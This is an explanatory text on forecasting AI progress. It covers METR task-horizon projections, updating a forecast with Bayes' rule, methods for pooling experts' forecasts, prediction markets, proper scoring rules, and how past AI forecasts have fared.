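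In December 2025 the team replaced the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) still starts from METR's trend but lets computing power and staff grow more slowly in later years. It also separates coding from *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. With median inputs, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model's accelerating case to December 2031 in the new one. The team traces the five-year delay to four changes:

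| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI that can do only part of the research | About 2 years |
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for the horizon trend | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | About 1 year |

The largest delay came partly from correcting another assumption in the old model, that improvements to software never get harder to find. The team says better modelling changed its views more than new information about AI did. So although the forecast slipped by years in 2025, AI progress had not slowed by that much.

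The shape of the curve still matters a great deal. In Kokotajlo's version, switching from accelerating growth to a plain exponential delays full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. If the exponential has a four-month doubling time, the date is 2030. The model can also produce progress that keeps accelerating or progress that peters out. In 38% of its simulations, once AI has taken over research, improvements in research taste alone make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last.

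The model's median for automated coding was late 2030, but Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and data shortages. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He had good reason to widen the range, because the earlier model had shifted by two years after one round of criticism.

For the task horizon, a forecaster can use a model like this to choose the median doubling time. If she expects AI to speed up research substantially before 2030, she might use 5 months instead of 7. If she expects ideas to become harder to find as quickly as AI improves, she would keep 7 months or choose a longer time.

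### Adding a chance that progress stops

The lognormal distribution covers fast and slow growth, but in every case the horizon keeps doubling. Progress could also stop altogether. The forecaster can give that possibility its own probability and combine it with the lognormal distribution.

Base rates give a rough idea of how likely it is. The horizon has been rising for about seven years without a stop, and about five more remain. With yearly trials, Laplace's rule gives this chance of at least one stop:

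1 − 8/13 = 38%

The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb with a similar result, that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. But that rule covers any break in a trend, including a speed-up or a mild slowdown, both of which the lognormal distribution already allows for. Laplace's rule also assumes that half of all such trends stop in their first year. If the forecaster thinks 5% is more realistic, Davidson's formula, with *N* at 20 instead of 2, gives:

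1 − 26/31 = 16%

She rounds this to 15%. The 5% is a judgement, and someone with a good record of how long technological trends last could improve on it.

A stop doesn't always leave the horizon in the lowest class, because growth might continue for years first. Suppose progress stops halfway, in July 2028. The horizon then has 29 months to grow instead of 58, and the same calculation gives 44%, 39%, 11% and 6% from the lowest class to the highest. To mix the two cases, she multiplies each by its probability. For the lowest class:

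0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 44% = 15%

| Horizon at the end of 2030 | No stop | 15% chance of a stop in July 2028 | 15% chance of an immediate stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under one month | 10% | 15% | 23% |
| One month to one year | 33% | 34% | 28% |
| One to ten years | 24% | 22% | 21% |
| Beyond ten years | 33% | 29% | 28% |

The last column assumes growth stopped at 12 hours, which is low now that METR has put a later model at 16 hours or more. The timing of the stop greatly affects the probability of the lowest class but barely affects that of the highest. A 15% chance of a stop can reduce any class's probability by at most 15% of its value, so a forecaster who finds 33% far too high for the top class would have to change another assumption.

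If she chose a spread of 0.6 partly because progress might stop, the slow end of the lognormal distribution already includes that possibility. She should narrow the spread before adding a separate 15%, so that she doesn't count it twice.

### Revising the forecast after a measurement

Forecasters should also say how new evidence would change their numbers. Kokotajlo did part of this in December 2025. He wrote that if AI companies' revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, he would expect powerful AI sooner, and if it only doubled or grew more slowly, he would expect it later. He didn't say how much his dates would move. *Bayes' rule* supplies the amount:

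P(class | evidence) = P(evidence | class) × P(class) ÷ P(evidence)

The vertical bar means "given". P(evidence | class), the *likelihood*, is the probability of seeing the evidence if that class is the true one.

Suppose that in February 2027 an independent group with a longer set of tasks estimates the best AI system's horizon at more than 50 hours. That would be slightly more than two doublings in a year. If the horizon is going to end up beyond ten years, it will have to double in less than 5.4 months on average, so the forecaster gives such a result an 80% chance. The other 20% allows for growth that starts slowly and speeds up later, or for an estimate that is too low. If the horizon will still be under one month at the end of 2030, she gives the result only a 5% chance, to allow for a burst of progress followed by a stop, or for an estimate that is much too high.

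She starts from the forecast with a 15% chance of a stop in July 2028:

| Class | Before | Likelihood | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under one month | 15% | 5% | 0.8% | 2% |
| One month to one year | 34% | 20% | 6.8% | 16% |
| One to ten years | 22% | 50% | 11.0% | 26% |
| Beyond ten years | 29% | 80% | 23.2% | 56% |

The products add up to about 42%, the probability she would have assigned to this result in advance. Dividing each product by that total gives the last column.

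If the estimate comes in at 50 hours or less, the likelihoods are 95%, 80%, 50% and 20%. Her probabilities become 24%, 47%, 19% and 10%. Weighting the two revised forecasts by the chance of each result gives back the original forecast, with 29% for the top class:

0.42 × 56% + 0.58 × 10% = 29%

This always holds, so she can use it to check her forecast. If both results would make her raise the probability of the top class, her current probability for that class is too low.

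Only the ratios between the likelihoods affect the answer. For example, in all four classes, an AI company would be close to certain to announce in 2027 that its latest model is its best yet, so the announcement should not change the forecast.

Writing the likelihoods down before seeing the result also makes it harder to adjust them to suit a favourite conclusion. Each piece of evidence should count only once. A forecaster who has already shortened her median doubling time because of METR's investigation at Anthropic shouldn't count it again when she applies Bayes' rule.

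### Tracing each number to its input

A critic who dislikes one of the final percentages can now look for the input behind it. The table changes one input at a time in the forecast that includes a stop in July 2028, before any update:

| Input changed | Value used | Alternative | Under one month | Beyond ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | — | 15% | 29% |
| Starting horizon | 12 hours | 5.3 hours | 26% | 24% |
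| Starting horizon | 12 hours | 60.6 hours | 1% | 44% |
| Median doubling time | 7 months | 5 months | 6% | 49% |
| Spread | 0.6 | 0.3 | 6% | 17% |
| Chance of a stop | 15% | 38% | 23% | 23% |

The alternative starting horizons are the two ends of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6. Better tests could settle the starting horizon fairly soon. The median doubling time will take longer to settle, because even after a year of fast growth, the rate could change in the almost four years left. The spread and the chance of a stop depend on judgements about which past cases resemble this one, and critics can challenge them only with a better comparison class or a better argument.

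A critic who thinks a 29% chance of a horizon beyond ten years is far too high can challenge the assumptions behind it. She might expect a doubling time of 10 months because ideas are getting harder to find, or give a stop a much higher chance because she expects investment to collapse. Either objection leads to a new number that others can examine. She could also reasonably doubt the roughly 6 percentage points that come from doubling times shorter than 89 days, which would mean tasks of more than 5,600 working years. But removing those outcomes and sharing their 6 points among all the others would still leave about a 24% chance of a horizon beyond ten years. To bring the figure down to 5%, she would have to argue that sustained growth at anything like the recent rate is very unlikely.

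## Combining forecasts that disagree

A forecaster who has estimated her own distribution for the task horizon will find that other careful people have different ones. These people may know things she doesn't, so their forecasts are evidence, but she needs a rule for combining several probabilities into one.

### Two ways to average

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that the horizon will exceed ten working years at the end of 2030, and another gives 60%. *Linear pooling* adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of forecasters, *m*:

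*p* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₘ) ÷ *m*

(10% + 60%) ÷ 2 = 35%

The main alternative is the *geometric mean of odds*. The odds of an event, *o*, are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% becomes 0.111 and 60% becomes 1.5. This rule multiplies the odds together and takes the *m*-th root:

*o* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

√(0.111 × 1.5) = 0.408

0.408 ÷ (1 + 0.408) = 29%

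The answer is lower than 35% because this rule gives confident forecasts more influence, and 10% is much further from an even chance than 60% is.

If she thinks one of the two forecasters has the right model of AI progress but has no idea which, the chance is half of 10% plus half of 60%, or 35%. The geometric mean makes more sense when each forecaster has seen a different part of the evidence. Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert checks the first bed, finds nothing and splits nearly all her probability between the other two. Another does the same after checking the second bed. Anyone who heard both reports would be almost sure the monster was under the third bed. Averaging the forecasts gives that bed only 50%, while the geometric mean gives it 95%.

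With three or more outcomes, the geometric rule takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The result therefore depends on how we divide the outcomes. In another of Neyman's examples, one expert gives sunny, cloudy and rainy weather probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and a second gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. The geometric rule puts the chance of sun at 75%, but at 68% if we merge cloudy and rainy into "not sunny". The linear average is 67.5% either way.

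The geometric rule is also very sensitive to tiny probabilities. Two groups convened by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and 0.12%. The average is 10% and the geometric mean is 1.7%. If the sceptics had said 0.012%, the average would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would be 0.5%. Few people can tell a chance of 1 in 800 from 1 in 8,000. Under the geometric rule, a single forecast of zero also makes the pooled forecast zero.

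### Pushing the result outward

Both rules can be too cautious. Neyman imagines a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Two experts have each seen one flip, which landed heads, so by Laplace's rule of succession each gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. If they saw the same flip, the right pooled forecast is 2/3. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice in two tries, and the right forecast is 3/4.

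Forecasters correct for this by *extremizing*, which means moving the pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. A power of √3 (about 1.73), for example, would turn the 29% above into 17%. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) derives this number by working out how far to extremize the average of a large group's estimates when nobody knows how much the experts' information overlaps. It also shows that no fixed factor is ideal, because it is best not to extremize at all if the experts all know the same things, and to extremize a lot if their information is independent.

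*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, for one model of how experts' information overlaps, that moving a pooled forecast slightly closer to 0 or 1 is more likely to improve it than to worsen it. This does not guarantee an improvement on any one question, or from a large adjustment.

Neyman's thesis recommends pushing the combined forecast away from what the experts believed before they saw their separate evidence, which need not be 50%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) overlooks this when it argues that someone who reads ten essays, all giving AGI a 20% chance within 20 years, might drop to 10% or 7%, provided the essays draw on different sources. But suppose all ten writers began with a base rate of 4%, and their evidence raised it to 20%. Combining ten separate pieces of evidence for AGI should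 raise the forecast further. With a power of √3, pushing away from 50% gives 8%, while pushing away from 4% gives 48%. In practice, ten essays about AGI would probably cite many of the same surveys and charts, which is a reason not to push much in either direction.

### What has scored best

Neyman's thesis reports that the geometric mean has typically been more accurate than the plain average on real forecasts, and that moving the result closer to 0% or 100% has improved it further. Much of that evidence comes from a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues, with about 1,300 forecasters and 69 questions on geopolitics.

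The gains from a better formula can be small. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with recent forecasts given more weight, the geometric mean had a Brier score of 0.116, against 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the average (lower is better). Without the extra weight, the geometric mean scored 0.130 and the average 0.138, so favoring recent forecasts helped more than choosing the better formula. Raising the odds to the power of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score, and did worse on a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

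In tests of AI forecasters, pushing forecasts away from 50% by a fixed factor did not reliably improve them. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), it raised an AI system's averaged forecasts to the level of superforecasters. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied a factor of √3 to a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, and its Brier score got 1.68% worse. Averaging ten runs of the same forecaster improved the score by 6.57%. All ten runs came from one model, so most of that gain probably came from cancelling out random variation.

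Most questions in such tests resolve within months, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions that 169 experts and superforecasters answered in 2022 and that had resolved about three years later. The group's median was much more accurate than a typical member, by about one standard deviation. However, the median didn't beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

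The group also underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The average of the two is 5.5% and the geometric mean is 4.5%. Extremizing the geometric mean by a factor of √3 lowers it to 0.5%. Averaging can cancel errors in opposite directions, but both of these forecasts were too low, and extremizing would have made the combined forecast worse.

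For a question about 2030, decent evidence supports combining several forecasts, much less supports preferring the geometric mean, and very little supports moving the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. Averaging whole distributions also keeps the answer from depending on how the forecaster divided the outcomes.

### Ord's case for a broad distribution

In his essay for Forethought, Ord bases his case for broad distributions on the lasting disagreement among experts. When a forecaster disagrees with someone equally well informed, the other person sees things more clearly about half the time, yet a narrow distribution gives little probability to the other person's view. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all their evidence and rules of thumb.

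Ord adds that the experts are unsure themselves. In Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates of when transformative AI would arrive, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. He thinks mixing the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra would be a reasonable approach.

Mixing distributions makes them broader because it adds the disagreement between forecasters to each one's own uncertainty. Suppose two forecasters use lognormal distributions for the doubling time of the task horizon. Their medians are 4 and 12 months, and each has a narrow spread of 0.3. An equal mixture has a median of about 7 months and a spread of 0.63:

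√(0.3² + 0.55²) = 0.63

The 0.55 is half the distance between the two forecasters' medians on the logarithmic scale. This gives the earlier worked forecast (median 7 months, spread 0.6) some support that it lacked, but only if the two forecasters fairly represent informed opinion.

#### Experts copy one another

AI forecasters read the same METR results and talk to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the errors of *m* equally good forecasters have a correlation of *r*, their average is about as accurate as that of this many independent forecasters:

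*m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a hundred forecasts is about as informative as averaging two independent ones. One forecaster, commenting on Ord's essay for Forethought, tries to avoid adding to this correlation by publishing numbers close to what he would believe if he deferred to nobody. But he admits that he can't fully separate his own views from other people's, because he formed them by talking to many people.

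Forecasters' reliance on shared evidence is a good reason to count sources instead of forecasters, and to be suspicious when a large group agrees. Such agreement doesn't justify a narrow distribution, because if everyone relies on one misleading chart, the truth could lie outside the whole group's range.

#### Some forecasters are better than others

If one forecaster has a better record, a weighted average can give her more influence, but a relevant record can be hard to find. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with views about long-run risk. Experts did better on four questions about AI progress, giving the actual outcomes an average chance of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. That is some reason to trust experts more on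 AI, but four surprises in the same direction would make any group that expected fast progress look more accurate.

Giving some forecasters moderately more weight than others often changes the combined forecast little. In the safety report's pilot study, experts gave a sudden speed-up a 20% chance and superforecasters gave it 8%. Counting the experts twice raises the average from 14% to 16%.

A stronger objection is that one forecast may have better arguments than another, because Ord's "half the time" applies only to equals. Anyone who has found a serious mistake in a forecast, as titotal did in the model behind *AI 2027*, should give that forecast less weight. The forecaster who commented on Ord's essay gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five, and thinks there are good arguments for those numbers. He concedes that the arguments aren't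 clear-cut, and that deferring to others would make his distribution a bit wider and its median later. People with opposite forecasts feel just as sure of their own arguments, so feeling that you have the better case shouldn't count for much unless you can point to a specific mistake in theirs.

#### Two camps with a gap between them

Pooling can also favour an outcome that nobody expects. Here are the probabilities from the two forecasters with medians of 4 and 12 months, again starting from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026:

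| Horizon at the end of 2030 | Median of 4 months | Median of 12 months | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under one month | under 1% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |
| One month to one year | 1% | 71% | 36% | 33% |
| One to ten years | 14% | 8% | 11% | 46% |
| Beyond ten years | 84% | under 1% | 42% | 21% |

The last column shows the result of pooling the full curves before dividing them into classes. One to ten years becomes the most likely class, though neither forecaster gives it more than 14%. This could be right if one forecaster has good evidence against slow growth and the other has good evidence against fast growth, like the experts who checked different beds. But if they disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development, and the answer is either yes or no, this method wrongly puts the probability in the middle.

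The linear average avoids this problem, since it never gives a class a higher probability than the most confident forecaster does. Ord's suggested mixture is also linear, so the objection applies only when people reduce the mixture to one number or smooth it into one hump. The mixture's median is about 7 months, a doubling time that both forecasters consider unlikely. A single lognormal curve with the same median and spread gives the middle class 23%, compared with 11% in the mixture and 24% in the worked forecast. A forecaster who thinks opinion splits into two camps should show both humps to whoever uses the forecast.

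Despite these objections, Ord's argument still holds as a case against narrow distributions. But a forecaster can't use it to work out exactly how broad her distribution should be or where its middle should lie, because that depends on whom she counts as a peer. In a later interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he lists dismissing dissenting experts among the common mistakes, but forecasters still have to decide who counts as an expert.

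### Reading medians and market prices

Websites and surveys often publish forecasts that have already been pooled. A few extreme answers hardly move a community median, but the medians for several outcomes don't have to add up to 100%. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert medians for slow, moderate and rapid progress add up to 94%. Rescaling them to total 100% gives 26% for slow, 53% for moderate and 21% for rapid progress.

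In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price combines their views, weighted by how much each person stakes. This works best when the question is clear and traders get paid soon.

Questions about Aaronson and Barak's five worlds meet neither condition. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) had 245 forecasters and is due to resolve in 2050. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has two versions that resolve in 2150, Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?* and Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, shown here in that order:

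| World | Metaculus, October 2025 | Manifold, May 2025 | Manifold, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | — | 6% | 10% |
| Futurama | 30% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 26% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 18% | 19% | 38% |
| Paperclipalypse | — | 30% | 7% |

On Metaculus, AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse shared the remaining 25% or so. The two Manifold markets put human extinction at 30% and 7%. The prices are seven months apart, but news about AI is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

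Normally, traders would close such a gap. With real money, someone could buy a $7 ticket that pays $100 if Paperclipalypse happens and a $70 ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. Together the tickets would cost $77 and guarantee $100, provided both markets resolved the same way. But the buyer would have to wait until 2150, and by then $77 saved at 5% interest would have grown to more than $32,000. One trader pointed out the markets' overlap for "anyone [who] cares about arbitrage in 120 years". Another gave a more practical reason to bet, that other people's opinions might move the price.

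It is also unclear what would count as winning. Manifold's moderators are to resolve one market according to their opinions. The creator of the other calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and plans to use the market's own prices as a guide to the answer, so traders are partly betting on what other traders will think. The worlds also overlap, and one participant asked what would happen if there were several godlike AIs and only some were benevolent.

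These prices are best treated as informal polls of people who like betting on AI. They are weak evidence that these bettors don't consider the five worlds equally likely, and they can't support a claim that extinction has a 7% or a 30% chance. A market on whether METR will report a horizon above 50 hours by February 2027 would be far more useful to someone forecasting 2030, because traders could check the answer and collect their winnings within months.

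## Checking and defending the numbers

A forecaster can check straight away whether her probabilities contradict each other, but she can score them only once the outcomes are known. Nobody will ever score a forecast of human extinction, and some critics think governments should ignore such numbers partly for that reason.

### Five tests before publishing

- The classes add up to 100%.
- The probability of an event and the probability of its opposite, estimated separately, also add up to 100%.
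- A class keeps its probability when the forecaster divides the same outcomes differently.
- Conditional forecasts multiply out. For any event A, P(class) = P(A) × P(class | A) + P(not A) × P(class | not A).
- No single input decides the result without the forecaster noticing and telling her readers.

Here are one forecaster's answers about the task horizon at the end of 2030, given on several different days:

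| Test | Her answers | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Four classes, from lowest to highest | 15%, 35%, 30% and 35% | They add up to 115% |
| Event and opposite | 50% that the horizon reaches one working year, 40% that it doesn't | They add up to 90% |
| Another division | 20% for 10 to 100 working years, 25% for anything longer | The top class has risen from 35% to 45% |
| Conditional forecasts | 40% that AI does most AI research by the end of 2028. The top class has a 70% chance if so and 20% if not | They put the top class at 40% |

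Dividing the four classes by 1.15 would make them add up to 100%, but it would leave the other contradictions in place.

She does better to start again from the broadest question, whether the horizon will reach one working year. So far she has given three different probabilities for this. She stated 50%, implied 60% by giving the opposite 40%, and implied 65% through her two upper classes. She expects a doubling time of about 7 months, which makes reaching one year slightly more likely than not, so she settles on 55%. She then divides the 55% into 20% for one to ten years and 35% for anything longer, and the remaining 45% into 15% and 30%. If she splits the top class at 100 years again, the probabilities of the two parts must add up to 35%.

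That leaves the conditional forecasts. On reflection, she can find good reasons for only a 30% chance that AI will do most AI research by the end of 2028:

0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 20% = 35%

She could also have removed this contradiction by raising the top class to 40%. The tests show that some of the numbers are wrong, but she needs evidence to decide which.

For the last test, she changes one input at a time. The median doubling time mattered most in the worked forecast, so anyone publishing that forecast should say so. The first timelines model behind *AI 2027* failed this test because its early dates came mostly from the assumed shape of one curve.

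Experts contradict themselves too. Alexander notes that in the 2016 survey, AI researchers gave 2020 as the year by which AI would have an even chance of classifying images, but also put the chance by 2026 at 50%. It also helps to check that a forecast is possible. In a survey about AI in 2025, some people predicted an average score on one set of tasks that was higher than the maximum.

Even so, a forecast of 97% for the lowest class and 1% for each of the others can pass every test.

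### Rules that reward honesty

The Brier score works for any number of classes:

Brier score = Σ (*p* − *o*)²

The sum runs over the classes. For each one, *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if that class occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. (The common version for yes-or-no questions counts only one of the two squares.) The *logarithmic score* uses only the probability of the class that occurs:

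logarithmic score = ln *p*

Its best possible value is zero, and everything else is negative.

Not every rule encourages people to report what they believe. Suppose a website paid forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance, but reports *p*, would expect this much:

0.3 × *p* + 0.7 × (1 − *p*) = 0.7 − 0.4 × *p*

She would earn the most by reporting 0%, so the rule would pay her to exaggerate.

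The Brier score removes that temptation. If she believes the chance is *q* and reports *p*, her expected penalty on a yes-or-no question is:

*q* × (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*) × *p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q* × (1 − *q*)

She can't change the last term, and the squared gap is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Honesty is also best under the logarithmic score. If she believes the probability is 30%, her expected score is −0.61 if she reports 30%, −0.69 if she reports 50% and −0.76 if she reports 10%. Scoring rules under which honest reporting gives the best expected score are called *proper*.

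The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 2, while the logarithmic score has no lower limit. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no later success can make up for.

#### Beating equal shares

Someone who knows nothing about AI can give each of the four classes 25% and always score ln(1/4), or −1.39. A forecaster should expect to do better. The table compares equal shares with two versions of the worked forecast, one with a median doubling time of 5 months and one with 7 months and a chance that progress stops:

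| Class that occurs | Equal shares | 3%, 19%, 22%, 55% | 15%, 34%, 22%, 29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under one month | −1.39 | −3.51 | −1.90 |
| One month to one year | −1.39 | −1.66 | −1.08 |
| One to ten years | −1.39 | −1.51 | −1.51 |
| Beyond ten years | −1.39 | −0.60 | −1.24 |

The 5-month forecast scores better than equal shares only if the top class occurs. Anyone who believes its numbers should still publish them, because they give an expected score of about −1.1, which is also better than equal shares. If the 7-month forecast is right, though, the 5-month forecast has an expected score of −1.6, worse than equal shares. The 7-month forecast's expected score by its own numbers is −1.34, barely better than equal shares, so anyone who publishes it is claiming to know very little about which class will occur.

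If the top class occurs, the 5-month forecast will have given it 2.2 times the probability that equal shares did. Someone who initially thought the two were equally likely to be the better guide should then be only about 69% confident that the 5-month forecast is better.

The benchmark also depends on how outcomes are divided into classes. Splitting the top class in two would lower the score for equal shares to −1.61, so everyone has to agree on the classes in advance. A harder benchmark is a rule that assumes nothing will change. Individual experts and superforecasters couldn't beat such a rule in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

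### How forecasts of AI have done

The clearest evidence of overconfidence comes from the ranges people give. In *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), Carlini, a computer security researcher, analysed what readers of his website predicted about AI in 2027 and 2030. He had asked for ranges with a 90% chance of containing the answer. When asked how the best AI system would rank in a programming contest, readers gave ranges so narrow and so scattered that at most half could be right whatever happened, so bad luck could not explain the misses. They had been free to answer "between 0% and 100%". Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought AI was a fad.

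AI researchers predicted progress well in a 2016 survey and badly in a 2022 one. In 2016, they estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. When Alexander graded their median dates in 2023, six were too early and six too late. Only one milestone fell outside their 90% ranges, because AI still couldn't beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds. When researchers answered the same questions in 2022, nine milestones came earlier than they expected and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90% ranges. The 2022 group expected AI to win at top-level poker in 2027, although it had already done so in 2019.

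The nine misses weren't independent, because a single product, ChatGPT, reached five of the milestones three months after the survey. Alexander also suspects that the success in 2016 was partly luck. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, as if people were partly picking dates that felt comfortably far away.

#### Mostly too slow

People with proven forecasting records have also underestimated AI. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran contests to forecast AI test scores in 2021 and again for 2023, and progress beat the forecasts both times. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9%, 7% and 20% to the scores that AI later reached on three tests, while experts gave 21%, 25% and 44%. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology.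 They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their mistake about AI therefore did not come from a general habit of underestimating technology.

Metaculus forecasts about AI have been better than a simple rule. Alexander cites Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 resolved questions, in which Metaculus forecasts comfortably beat Laplace's rule of succession. Their lead was about 30% smaller on the 56 questions about AI, though those questions may have been harder.

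The same thing has happened with the task horizon. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR put the 80% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

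The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to confirm it. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

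Todd traces many of his errors to early 2025, when he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued at the faster rate. The worked forecast requires the same choice, and his experience is some reason to prefer a median doubling time of 5 months to one of 7. However, 18 months of fast growth doesn't establish how fast progress will be over the next four years.

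#### But not always

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly early in their careers and worried about AI, who made forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench, where 1 matches a solution by human experts) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
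| Cybersecurity contest tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard maths problems (FrontierMath) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

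The group was close on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. It underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the starting figure was several months out of date. It also expected over three times as much public concern as there was. Half of the group thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That half predicted the year's results about as well as the rest, so a year of results barely helps to choose between short and long timelines.

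Some individuals have predicted much faster progress than occurred. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several examples, including Elon Musk's statement that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

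AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). A scenario has no probabilities to score, so the group compared the predicted pace of progress with the actual pace. Across the main categories, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted speed. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had reached 74.5% by the middle of the year, below the predicted 85%, but OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

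Averaging all 15 predictions would have given a more flattering 75%, and their median was 84%. The team preferred 65% because seven of the 15 were about computing power. It also disclosed that the 80% task horizon had kept pace with a typical run of its model but not with the graph it had shared in 2025, which contained an error. People grading their own work can easily choose a lenient method, so it counts in the team's favour that it chose a harsher one and published every prediction in a spreadsheet. Todd reports a later estimate of 70% to 90%.

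The team's dates moved later during 2025 and slightly earlier in 2026. We should expect such reversals from people who respond to evidence, even though changing direction can look like indecision. Nobody can know in advance whether the next surprise will support an earlier or a later date.

#### One mistake or many

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports two explanations for why skilled forecasters have kept underestimating AI. The first is that the abilities of AI systems tend to rise together, so the many misses may amount to a single mistake about 2022 to 2026, and even good forecasters make some mistakes. The second is that superforecasters' usual method, starting from a base rate and adjusting it a little, may not work for AI. People who trusted one big idea, that more computing power reliably makes AI better, have done well.

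The record so far fits both explanations. Either way, a forecaster shouldn't just add a few points to every number. In the 2025 survey, the same people were too low on revenue and too high on public concern, so adjusting every number to correct one error would have made the other worse.

### Are some probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the frequency of small ones, but no comparable theory covers AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed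 up as numbers".

Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave practically zero. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts people's freedom, and that an estimate without a method behind it isn't such a reason.

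#### Can a track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is not enough reason to trust a forecaster on tiny risks, because it would hide a tendency to exaggerate them. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score, we would need about a hundred million events with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

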